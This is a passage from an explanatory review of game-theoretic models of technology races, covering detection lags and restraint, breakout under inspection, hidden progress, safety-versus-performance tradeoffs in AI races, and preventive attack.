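V_R = 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18

If a firm stops and its rival never notices, its profits shrink at β under the same hazard, so the stop is worth

V_S(0) = 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74

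If both stop together, each keeps its current profit in safety forever, which is worth 1/r = 10.

A firm that stops first, with a rival that will stop on hearing the news, gets something between 0.74 and 10:

V_S(ω) = V_S(0) + [ω/(ω + r + λ + β)] × [1/r − V_S(0)]

The first bracket is the chance that the news arrives before the disaster, adjusted for discounting and for the profits lost in the meantime. When the average lag rises from two time units to 50, the bracket falls from 27 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and the value of stopping first falls from 3.24 to 0.88, which is less than the value of racing forever.

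### When racing forever sustains itself

Suppose firm A expects firm B to race until it hears that A has stopped. A can race forever, or it can race for a while and then stop. Because neither the hazard nor the growth rates change in this example, a stop that is not worthwhile today will not be worthwhile later either. Racing forever is therefore A's best plan if V_S(ω) is no larger than V_R, and B can reason in the same way. Setting the two values equal gives the threshold

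ω̄ = rα/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

Perpetual racing is an equilibrium at any detection rate below ω̄. With other payoffs, whether stopping first is better than racing forever may change as the technology advances, so ω̄ is defined more generally as the rate below which stopping first is never better, at any level of technology.

Restraint is still possible when detection is slow. If each firm is certain that the other is about to stop, both can stop at the same moment, without waiting to detect that the other has stopped. Below the threshold, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria, as in the one-shot trust dilemmas. With instant detection, the firms would stop at the ceiling in every equilibrium.

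The threshold is remarkably lax. It corresponds to an average lag of 15 time units, when the race itself lasts only one on average. At that lag, a firm that stops has just a one in sixteen chance of being noticed before the disaster. It is willing to take that chance because success is worth so much more than racing. These are the effects of changing one number at a time:

| Change to the example | Longest average lag before perpetual racing becomes an equilibrium |
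|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Discount rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 5 |
| Hazard of 0.6 instead of 1 | 7 |
| Own progress raises profits at 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Rival's progress lowers profits at 0.05 instead of 0.25 | 11 |

A more impatient firm cares less about the safe years that follow a joint stop, so it needs faster detection before it will stop first. A higher hazard has the opposite effect, because it makes racing worth less. Stronger rivalry, shown in the last row, does not require faster detection, because a rival's progress hurts a racing firm for as long as the race lasts but hurts a firm that has stopped only until the rival notices and stops too.

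Part of the laxness comes from the low discount rate relative to the hazard. If the time unit were ten years, the hazard would be 10 per cent a year, but the firms would discount the future at only 1 per cent. At a more ordinary 10 per cent, with profits growing by 5 per cent a year from a firm's own progress and shrinking by 2.5 per cent from its rival's, the threshold would be an average lag of 15 years. That is one and a half times the average length of the race, instead of 15 times. (The paper's own numbers break one of its stated conditions, that r be larger than α − β. This seems harmless, since a hazard above α is enough to keep every payoff in the example finite.)

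### Waiting for the other to stop first

If detection is faster than the threshold requires, every equilibrium in this example ends the race at some point. The firms may still not stop immediately, because they are in a war of attrition in which each would rather stop second.

The value of being second is that of racing beside a rival who has already stopped, and stopping as soon as the news arrives:

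V_W(ω) = (r + ω)/[r(ω + r + λ − α)]

At a detection rate of 10, stopping second is worth 9.53 and stopping first is worth 8.90, so a firm gains 0.63 by outlasting its rival. Fudenberg and Koh approximate this gain as (α + β)/(rω), which gives 0.75. The gain is small because the detection lag is short. If both firms hold out, the value of an eventual joint stop falls from 10 at a rate of (λ − α + β)/r, or 7.5 per time unit. A firm that holds out for the average lag, a tenth of a time unit, therefore loses about as much as it could gain by outlasting its rival.

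Faster detection shrinks the prize but doesn't change the danger of delay, so the delay has to shrink roughly in proportion to the detection lag. Suppose both firms expect to stop together on some later date. If the date is near, neither gains by stopping earlier, since it would give up progress without ending the danger much sooner. If the date is too far off, either would do better to stop immediately, because the other would stop too once it found out. The table gives the latest date on which a joint stop can hold.

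| Average detection lag | Latest date for a joint stop | Chance of disaster before then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 1% |

As the average lag approaches 15, this date moves later without limit. A lag of one time unit is well below this threshold and therefore rules out an endless race, but it still allows an equilibrium in which disaster is more likely than not.

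For more general payoffs, Fudenberg and Koh limit the overshoot, meaning how far the frontier goes beyond the ceiling. They need what they call the tail condition, which applies at every level of technology past the ceiling. When the firms are level, a rival's progress must always reduce a firm's profits at some minimum proportional rate, κ₀. And the hazard plus the proportional damage done by a rival that has moved ahead must never exceed some maximum, Λ. If the detection rate is above

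ω_cap = eΛ(r + Λ)/κ₀

then every equilibrium stops in finite time, and the expected overshoot is at most

1/ω + eΛ/[κ₀(ω − ω_cap)]

The proof compares two losses. A firm that stops first loses at most a fraction Λ/ω of what a joint stop would give it. While both firms delay, it loses at least κ₀/e of that payoff per unit of time, over any interval no longer than 1/(r + Λ). A firm will hold out only if its expected loss from delay is no larger than its loss from stopping first. This limits the expected delay within each interval and means that the chance of both firms still racing at the end of an interval is at most ω_cap/ω. Over several intervals these chances multiply, so a long race is very unlikely. The term 1/ω allows for the time the second firm takes to learn that the first has stopped.

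In the example, κ₀ is 0.25 and Λ is 1.25, so the general result requires a detection rate above 18.3, about 275 times the threshold of 1/15. At a rate of 20, its upper limit on the expected overshoot is 8.3 time units, far longer than the race's average length of one time unit. At a rate of 100, the limit is 0.18, still much more than the 0.011 in the table. The result is more useful for showing that the overshoot eventually shrinks in proportion to the lag than for estimating its size. For constant hazards and exponential profits, Fudenberg and Koh prove separately that a detection rate of exactly 1/15 divides races that can last forever from races that must end.

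### A rival that may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Suppose instead that each firm is, independently, either ordinary, with the payoffs described above, or of a type that never stops. Let p be the chance that a firm is ordinary. The trust odds are then

ℓ = p/(1 − p)

The idea comes from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. In their model, a monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. Fighting an entrant costs the monopolist more than sharing the market with it, so competitors would enter freely if everyone were certain of this. But if competitors see a small chance that the monopolist likes to fight, even one that doesn't can gain by fighting early entrants to keep later ones in doubt.

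A frightening reputation is less useful in the race. If an ordinary firm convinced its rival that it would never stop, the rival would get 0.74 by stopping and 1.18 by racing, so the rival would race too and the firm would gain nothing. In Hendricks's adoption race, a small doubt about the rival prolonged restraint because the rival might be a harmless imitator. Here, doubt about whether the rival is capable of restraint makes restraint harder.

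A firm that never stops need not be irrational. In the example, a firm that believed the hazard was 0.4 instead of 1 would go on forever, because the 0.5 it gains from progress would always look worth the risk. Two sensible firms that disagree about the danger can therefore pose the same problem as a sensible firm and a fanatic. For this reason, "trust", Fudenberg and Koh's term for a firm's confidence in its rival in their July draft, seems better than "perceived rationality", which replaced it in the August version.

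An ordinary firm now has two ways to help end the race. One is to stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows. This gives V_S(ω) if the rival is ordinary and V_S(0) if it never stops, so it beats racing forever when

ℓ ≥ [V_R − V_S(0)]/[V_S(ω) − V_R]

The other is to stop at the same moment as an ordinary rival, on a date both expect. This gives 10 if the rival is ordinary. The temptation is to keep racing for the moment and stop only after news arrives that the rival really has stopped. Waiting for proof gives V_W(ω) instead of 10 if the rival is ordinary, and V_R instead of V_S(0) if it isn't. Stopping together is therefore better when

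ℓ ≥ [V_R − V_S(0)]/[1/r − V_W(ω)]

This second condition assumes that ω is at least β, which makes waiting indefinitely the best way to deviate. The longer a firm waits, the less reason it has to stop, because its rival's silence makes the rival less likely to be ordinary. If ordinary firms stop at the start, t time units of silence multiply the odds that the rival is ordinary by e^(−ωt). At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm that begins with 17 per cent trust has less than 3 per cent after four time units of silence.

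The top line is the same in both conditions. It is the loss from stopping when the rival never will, which is only 0.44 in the example. At a detection rate of 0.5, stopping first gains 2.07 over racing if the rival is ordinary, so it requires trust odds of 0.211, or a probability of 17 per cent. Waiting for proof loses 4.55 if the rival is ordinary, so stopping together requires odds of only 0.096, or 9 per cent. The expected payoffs at three levels of trust are:

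| Chance that the rival is ordinary | Race forever | Stop first | Stop together | Wait for proof of a joint stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| 12% | 1.18 | 1.04 | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 3.06 | 2.25 |

When trust is only 5 per cent, stopping first is worse than racing. Stopping together is slightly better than racing, but each firm would do even better by waiting for proof. If both wait, neither stops, so no proof arrives. Fudenberg and Koh show that every equilibrium is then a race to disaster, even if both firms are ordinary. In the model without this doubt, stopping together is an equilibrium however slowly the news travels.

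**Intermediate trust.** When trust is at 12 per cent, firms do better by stopping together than by waiting for proof, so ordinary firms can stop at the start. But if neither firm expects the other to stop on a particular date, stopping first is still worse than racing, so stopping together and racing are both equilibria.

**High trust.** At 25 per cent trust, stopping first is better than racing forever, so two ordinary firms are no longer certain to race forever, though they still might if each stops at a random time or not at all. When the trust odds are ℓ and the threshold for stopping first is ℓ̄, the chance that they race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)². A firm would hold out only if its rival were likely enough to stop, so neither can hold out with a probability above ℓ̄/ℓ unless the other is sure to stop. The limit on the chance of an endless race is 40 per cent with 25 per cent trust and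 4 per cent with 50 per cent trust. Stopping together at the start remains an equilibrium at this detection rate.

These thresholds show when a firm would try to stop, even if the attempt is unlikely to succeed. They are low because a firm whose rival will never stop has little to lose by trying. If either firm is of the type that never stops, the hazard continues until disaster strikes. When each firm has a 17 per cent chance of being ordinary, the chance that both are is only 3 per cent. Even when each firm's chance is 90 per cent, an outside observer should expect disaster in about one case in five, however well ordinary firms coordinate.

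### How faster detection can hurt

Faster detection makes a firm more willing to stop first, because an ordinary rival will follow sooner. But it makes the firm less willing to take part in a joint stop, because the firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped. At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm that waits for proof loses 4.55 if its rival has stopped. At a rate of 10, it loses only 0.47, about the same as the 0.44 it would lose by stopping beside an unstoppable rival. It would then need to be 48 per cent sure that its rival will stop before it would take part in a joint stop.

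| Average detection lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1.25 | 10.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 5.3% |
| None | Certainty | 4.7% |

The paper's example sets the trust odds at 0.09, a probability of just over 8 per cent. If detection is slow, ordinary firms can stop together. Once the detection rate rises above about 0.43, each firm would rather wait for proof, and firms race forever in every equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the rate passes about 1.79, at which point an endless race is no longer certain. Cutting the average detection lag from three time units to one would therefore remove any chance of restraint, while cutting it further to half a unit would restore that chance.

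With no detection lag, joint stopping fails unless trust is complete, because either firm could wait a moment to see whether the other stopped. The firms can still be sure of ending the race if both know which of them is expected to stop first and which to follow. Even then, the firm that stops first needs trust of nearly 5 per cent, because a rival that would ignore the stop will keep racing however quickly it learns of it.

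The harm from faster detection is limited in this example. The trust needed to stop first and the trust needed for a joint stop are equal, at 11.7 per cent, when the average lag is about 1.1 time units. A firm with more trust than that can always take part in one kind of stop or the other, whatever the detection rate. Faster detection also steadily lowers the trust needed to stop first, so it always makes an endless race harder to sustain. Fast enough detection rules out a joint stop at any level of trust short of certainty, because a firm then loses so little by waiting for proof. But this leaves the firms with no way to end the race only if their trust is also too low for either to stop first.

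This suggests that firms with little trust should either improve detection a lot or first build trust by other means, because a modest improvement in detection could leave them worse off. Faster detection would lose its harmful effect if the system required each firm to commit to stopping before receiving any news about the other, since neither could then wait for proof.

### How much depends on the example

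Some of these results hold for a wide range of payoffs. Faster detection always makes stopping first more attractive, and for any payoffs that meet the paper's basic assumptions, a stop that nobody ever notices is worse than racing forever. If the ceiling is finite, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium once detection is fast enough. The numbers depend much more on the payoffs chosen, and Fudenberg and Koh prove the trust results only for exponential profits and a constant hazard.

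The distribution of the lag makes a large difference, even when the average is the same. An exponential lag with an average of 15 time units still leaves a 6 per cent chance that the news arrives within the first time unit. Most of the benefit of stopping first comes from these early arrivals, because the race will probably have ended in disaster before a longer lag is over. If the lag were fixed, perpetual racing would be an equilibrium for any lag above 2.3 time units. With a fixed lag of two, a firm would need to be 70 per cent sure of its rival before stopping first, compared with 17 per cent for a random lag with the same average. An inspection system that reports on a fixed schedule could therefore be much less reassuring than its average lag suggests.

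The example also assumes that a joint stop removes all danger. If a hazard of 0.3 remained, a joint stop would be worth 2.5 instead of 10, and the longest acceptable average lag would fall from 15 time units to 2.25. If the remaining hazard were above 0.5, firms would not stop even when they saw their rival stop, because stopping would remove less danger than the progress was worth.

A hazard that rises without limit breaks the tail condition, so the general bound on the overshoot does not apply. The contest for market shares in the paper's account of the ceiling has such a hazard. Perpetual racing is then not an equilibrium at any positive detection rate, because the danger eventually becomes so great that even a slight chance of the rival noticing a stop in time makes stopping better than racing on. But that point may come too late to matter. With an average lag of 50 time units and the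 other numbers unchanged, stopping first would be worthwhile only if a constant hazard were above 2.75, more than five times the level at which two firms that could see each other would stop.

The trust a firm needs depends just as heavily on the payoffs. In the original example, it needs very little because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. With the yearly rates used above, 10 per cent for both the hazard and the discount rate, a joint stop is worth less than twice as much. At an average lag of one year, stopping first would then require 28 per cent trust in the rival, and joining a simultaneous stop would require 75 per cent. Faster detection would also do harm over a wider range of trust, from about 31 to 48 per cent. A firm with 40 per cent trust could join a simultaneous stop if the average lag was longer than about nine years, and could stop first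 if it was shorter than about three years and four months. Between those lags, neither would be worthwhile.

Finally, the model makes every stop permanent, so a firm needs to learn only once that its rival has stopped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow firms to pause and resume, and find that a fixed lag before a rival's progress becomes visible makes pacing harder to sustain. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds. News that a rival had paused would also go out of date, since the rival could have resumed, so each firm would have to keep watching the other for as long as the restraint lasted.

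## Uncertain breakthrough dates and hidden progress

Once two rivals have stopped, each has to worry that the other will secretly restart and win before anyone notices. Such an attempt is called a breakout. Its appeal depends on how soon it would succeed, which is hard to know for a technology nobody has built yet.

### Breakthrough or detection first

This model is only an illustration. A cheater achieves a breakthrough at hazard rate h, and the other side detects the cheating at rate ω. (Detection now means learning that a rival has restarted, not that it has stopped.) Whichever happens first decides the outcome. A side's payoff is T for winning by cheating, P for getting caught, and C for continued restraint.

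The breakthrough comes first with probability h/(h + ω), so cheating is worth (hT + ωP)/(h + ω) on average. Restraint holds if this is no more than C, which means that

ω/h ≥ (T − C)/(C − P)

The right-hand side is the ratio of a cheater's gain from winning to its loss from getting caught. With T = 100, C = 60 and P = 20, the gain and the loss are both 40, so detection must be at least as fast as the breakthrough. The average detection lag can then be up to two years if h is 0.5 a year, but only two months if h is 6 a year. Discounting does not change this condition, provided that the cheater enjoys the benefits of restraint until either the breakthrough or detection happens.

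| Change to the example | Longest average lag if a breakthrough takes a year on average |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Winning is worth 180 | 4 months |
| Restraint is worth 80 | 36 months |
| Getting caught is worth −20 | 24 months |

Detection deters a cheater only if getting caught leaves it worse off. If the other side could only restart a race that the cheater now led, P might be as high as C, in which case no speed of detection would deter cheating.

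A constant hazard also means the breakthrough could come on the first day. If the breakthrough always took exactly two years, a cheater would have to stay hidden the whole time, and the agreement would deter cheating with an average detection lag of up to 2.9 years, rather than two. But a side that had secretly done most of the work before the agreement would need to hide for much less time.

### Shared ignorance and private knowledge

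Suppose the breakthrough rate h is either 0.1 or 6 a year, with equal probability, so a breakthrough would take either ten years or two months on average. The detection rate is 3.05 a year, so detection takes about four months on average. The cheater needs at least a 50 per cent chance of winning to break even.

A side that cheats wins 3 per cent of the time if h is 0.1 and 66 per cent of the time if h is 6. If it does not know which value is right, its overall chance of winning is 35 per cent and its expected payoff is about 48, so it does not cheat. If it privately learns that h is 6, its expected payoff rises to 73 and it cheats. To deter it then, the other side would have to cut the average lag to two months.

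Restraint can therefore last despite great uncertainty about the date of a breakthrough if both sides are equally uncertain. It is harder to maintain if one side can find out more than the other, and each side has a reason to try. A side that could learn h before deciding whether to cheat would expect 66.5 instead of 60. A rival that knows this has to plan for the fastest breakthrough the cheater might know about, not for the average.

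Not knowing h deters cheating less if a cheater can give up and return to compliance unnoticed. With an average lag of eight months, an uninformed cheater that kept going until it won or got caught would expect only 54.5. But each week without a breakthrough makes it more likely that h is 0.1. If the cheater gave up after about ten weeks, it would expect 64.5, which makes a short attempt worthwhile. At the original lag of about four months, even a short attempt gains nothing. Lasting evidence of a failed attempt, such as records that inspectors could examine later, would make such attempts less attractive.

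### What forecasts imply about h

A forecast that a breakthrough has an even chance of coming within N years implies a constant hazard rate h of roughly 0.69/N.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 survey in which experts on average saw a 50 per cent chance of AI surpassing people at all job tasks by 2060, and contrasts it with press reports that human-level AI was about to arrive. The survey is now a poor guide to what experts think, but it shows how much such disagreements matter. Its average estimate implies an h of about 0.018 a year. Someone who saw an even chance within two years would put h at 0.35, 19 times as high. With the payoffs above, that difference would cut the longest tolerable detection lag from 55 years to less than three.

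These figures are not quite the h of a breakout. Public forecasts are usually about an open race with many competitors, while a secret project would have fewer people and less computing power. But a project that resumed work just short of a breakthrough might need only weeks, even if forecasts made before the pause had put the breakthrough far off.

Disagreement about when a breakthrough will come can also make it hard to agree on inspections. A state that expects one in 30 years will see little reason to accept intrusive inspections, while a state that expects one within a year will see little value in slow inspections. If each also suspects that the other's stated forecast is a bargaining position, they may fail to agree even though both would prefer restraint.

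### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

A competitor is more tempted to cheat when only it knows how much progress it has made. Not knowing a rival's progress can reduce that temptation, because it makes the race to be first less intense.

In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study two firms working towards a patent. Each firm's innovation improves in random steps that its rival cannot see. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, which leaves the other with less. In the equilibria they find, a firm patents once its innovation is worth more than a threshold that falls over time.

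The threshold falls because a firm knows only one thing about its rival, which is that the rival has not moved. At the start, the rival has probably achieved little, so waiting is fairly safe. Later, the rival has probably come close to the threshold, and one more step could make it move. Long inaction is therefore increasingly worrying when each firm knows the other can move, whereas in Hendricks's adoption race it was reassuring because it suggested that the rival could only imitate.

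Suppose each firm's innovation improves once a year on average, and each improvement adds an exponentially distributed value with a mean of 1. The patent is worth as much as the innovation, the loser gets nothing, research is free and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A firm without a rival would wait to patent until its innovation was worth 10. With a rival whose progress is hidden, the value at which a firm patents starts just below 10 and falls towards 0.9. If the firms could see each other's progress, they could not keep waiting once their innovations were worth more than about 1.8 in total, because each would try to patent before the other's next improvement ended the race.

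Secrecy therefore delays the first move. When the value of a firm's innovation affects only its own payoff, firms still move sooner than they would if they shared their information and profits. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why American firms patented more from the mid-1980s. They present this as an addition to other explanations, such as changes in patent law, and do not test it.

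A firm may not even know whether it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) models two possible competitors that arrive at random, secret times, and each learns of the other only when the other moves. Private information again tends to reduce the profit firms lose by hurrying. Unlike in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the pressure to move does not simply grow with time.

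Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, apply similar reasoning to scientists. A researcher privately has a breakthrough and decides how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but a rival may publish first and get the credit. Suppose an idea is worth 10 at first and gains 1 a month, and publishing second is worth nothing. If the chance of a rival publishing is 5 per cent a month, the researcher should wait ten months, until another month's work would add only 5 per cent to the value. If the chance is 8 per cent, the wait falls to two and a half months.

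This race has only one equilibrium when the two researchers are identical. If they differ, the more efficient one always lets its ideas mature longer. In an earlier summary of the work, Bobtcheff and colleagues add that researchers who discover ideas faster develop them for longer. The less able researcher is therefore more likely to publish unfinished work.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested a related model on records of protein structures, whose quality can be measured objectively. They predicted each project's citations from features known before it began, then compared projects near the top and bottom of the predicted range. Scientists completed the more promising structures over two months faster, and at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

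The difficulty of working on promising proteins does not seem to explain the relationship, because controlling for complexity made little difference. The relationship was also weaker among publicly funded groups that cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment, scientists who believed that a project was highly competitive expected to work faster and make fewer checks. This is strong evidence that people cut corners when they fear a hidden rival. The study did not compare secret races with open ones, so it does not show whether people would cut fewer corners if they could see the rival's progress.

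### Knowing a rival's capability

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined that question for dangerous technologies in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), whose model Emery-Xu and colleagues later extended. Each competitor has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and in the 2016 model the competitor with the highest performance always wins. The winner's technology works safely with a probability equal to the level of safety the winner chose. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits everyone.

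A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − η, where η measures enmity. Suppose η is 0.6 and the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by 0.3, and both know this. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The laggard therefore does not try to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it.

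The chance of disaster is therefore 50 per cent. It would be 90 per cent if the gap were 0.06, and zero if the gap were 0.6 or more. Learning a rival's position makes a race safer if the rival is far behind and more dangerous if it is close.

The next table shows the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the gap will be. Enmity is 0.9, and each side's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. A higher maximum means capability usually matters more than cutting corners. The percentages follow from Emery-Xu and colleagues' formulas for the case in which the better performer always wins.

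| Maximum capability | Neither side knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

The race is safest when neither side knows even its own capability, because a state that might already be well ahead has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that letting each side learn only its own capability never makes the race safer, much as private knowledge of h weakened restraint above. But complete ignorance is unrealistic, so in practice the choice is between the last two columns.

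When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak states that cut corners, and a weak state wins only if its rival is also weak. When both capabilities are public, two strong states that are nearly equal will also race dangerously. As the maximum possible capability rises, the chance that both states are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so disclosure eventually raises the risk.

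Emery-Xu and colleagues change one important assumption by allowing the weaker performer to win by luck. Their parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 in performance gives a 73 per cent chance of winning at m = 10 and 62 per cent at m = 5. Two states that know they are equal choose a safety level of 2/(mη) or 1, whichever is lower, where η is their enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, their chance of disaster is 78 per cent at m = 10 and 56 per cent at m = 5. At the same enmity, they take no risks when m is below about 2.2.

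Disclosure therefore does less harm when luck matters more, because equal rivals who know each other's capabilities gain less by cutting corners. A weak state that knows only its own capability reduces its risk-taking more slowly. In one of the paper's simulations, with a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that early research is usually less decisive because nobody knows which approach will work. On that view, states should disclose their capabilities early, since disclosure becomes more dangerous as the race nears its end.

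The atomic bomb is one of their examples. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States expanded its programme enormously, and in 1945 it tested the bomb even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

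Their other cases illustrate the effects of disclosure. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own because it believed it was behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Honest disclosure might have slowed this race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was narrowly behind, and the country hurried to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

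These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not measure how much risk each side took. The missile build-up was also largely about numbers of weapons, while the model is about being first with a new technology. More important for restraint, neither state in the model can stay out of the race or wait for the technology to become safer.

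### When waiting makes the technology safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, does allow states to wait. Each state's knowledge rises at random from level 1 to level 3, and each can see the other's level. At level 3, a state can deploy the technology safely. Before that, it can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a less powerful version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by e, the paper's measure of enmity.

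Consider two states tied at level 2. If both wait, each is equally likely to reach level 3 first, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose e is 0.6 and deploying the safer version has a 10 per cent chance of ending the race, made up of a 9 per cent chance of ending it safely and a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Waiting is worth −0.3 and deploying once before waiting again is worth −0.28, so each would deploy. If those chances were 6 and 4 per cent instead, deploying would be worth −0.31, and both could wait. Rivals who can see that they are tied may therefore hold back, because each still has a fair chance of winning safely.

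A laggard at level 1 has a worse chance of winning by waiting, and it can deploy only a version it barely understands. If enmity is low or this version is unlikely to work, the laggard waits, and the race is safer with a gap than with a tie. If enmity is high and the version is good enough to win, the laggard deploys it despite the risk. Everyone would then be safer if the laggard caught up, because it could deploy something equally powerful with less risk.

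This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, for whom a close race is the most dangerous kind. The models differ on whether a state can become safer by waiting. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state can gain safety only by giving up performance, so even a small gain is a serious sacrifice when a rival is close. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety also comes with knowledge, and a state that is level with its rival can risk waiting for it. A close race between AI developers could fit either model, depending on whether a few more months of research would make their systems much safer.

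The two papers are also about different kinds of openness. For Emery-Xu and colleagues, disclosure lets each side learn how capable the other is without changing either's capability. Espionage and shared research can also give a laggard the technology itself. Stafford and colleagues suggest that a world without secrets might make bitter rivals more careful by closing the gap between them. It might also turn harmless laggards into dangerous ones and give anyone with a temporary lead a reason to use it quickly. They raise these ideas for further study and do not derive them from the model.

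Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is low. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 21 per cent risk of disaster, both can wait at first, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4 per cent. If research cuts that risk to 16 per cent, both deploy immediately, and the overall chance rises to about 17 per cent. Further safety improvements then reduce the overall chance. Where enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their riskiest systems, so safety research is less likely to backfire.

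Under an agreement to stop work, each side needs to know whether the other has resumed, but not how close the other was to a breakthrough. If both sides learned that they were close, they might be more tempted to break the agreement. Inspectors looking for forbidden work will often also learn something about capability, so the sides have a reason to limit what inspectors report.

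## Attacking a rival's project instead of outrunning it

A state that learns its rival is close to a breakthrough can do something other than race. It can try to wreck the rival's project by hacking its computers, sabotaging its equipment or bombing its data centres. Strategists distinguish two motives for such an attack. A preemptive attack comes from a belief that the rival is about to strike. A preventive attack comes from a belief that the rival is growing stronger and will be harder to stop later. (In timing games, "preemption" covers any early move that comes from the fear of being second, whether or not the move is an attack.)

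Assurances about a rival's present plans can remove the preemptive motive, but they do much less to reduce the preventive motive, which concerns what the rival will be able to do in a few years.

### The fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether fear alone could push two sides into war when both prefer peace. In the version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

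Schelling's example gives each side these payoffs:

| Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0 |

He then supposes that each side has some chance of attacking even when it should not, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know these chances. If the rival's chance is P, holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P), so holding back is better as long as P is below one half. More generally, if the attacker gains h from a successful surprise attack and the victim loses h, holding back is better as long as P is below 1 − h.

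In this model, the two sides' fear of each other either adds nothing to the risk of war or makes war certain. It does not build a small risk into a large one. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, both otherwise hold back, and each knows that the other will. The chance of war is then 36 per cent, all of it from the original risk. But if one side's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence. The first side foresees this and attacks too, so war is certain.

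When people act from nervousness instead of calculation, fear can escalate gradually, because each side's fear makes it more likely to shoot, which frightens the other further. Schelling notes that a group that decides by vote can behave in a similar way. To get the same effect with a single rational decision-maker, he adds warning systems that can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber. A frightened side demands less evidence before it fires, so it is more likely to fire on a false alarm. This gives its rival more to fear, and the rival lowers its own standard of evidence. Both would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to enforce because neither can see how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis.

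One of his remedies is for the richer side to pay for improvements to the other's warning system. Another is for a side to give up its own ability to launch a surprise attack. Suppose one side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and its rival has a 60 per cent chance. Both would attack in self-defence, and each would get a payoff of 0. If the first side visibly could not surprise anyone, it would gain nothing by attacking, and it could hold back and expect a payoff of 0.08.

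### A rival that will be stronger next year

The standard account of preventive war comes from the political scientist Robert Powell. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites his 2006 work as the canonical example of how a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict even when both sides have complete information.

In a simple example, two states dispute an asset that yields 10 a year, which makes it worth 100 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. State A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, and war costs each side 10, so fighting now is worth 60 to A. Next year, B's new weapons will cut A's chance of winning to 20 per cent. Fighting will then be worth only 10 to A, and B will have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if B gave A all of this year's yield, waiting would be worth only about 19 to A.

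A therefore attacks now, although the war destroys 20 that the two could have shared. B would promise to remain generous, but both know it could break that promise once it was strong. Peace is impossible because the shift is so large and fast. If A's chance of winning were to fall only to 66 per cent, B could secure peace with this year's yield.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev argue in *The Armed Peace* that this explanation is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the problem. In their model, a war is a series of battles, and the two sides can settle at any point. Since both want to settle quickly, neither can credibly threaten a long war in response to a surprise attack. An attacker can therefore expect a shorter and less destructive war, so mutual deterrence fails.

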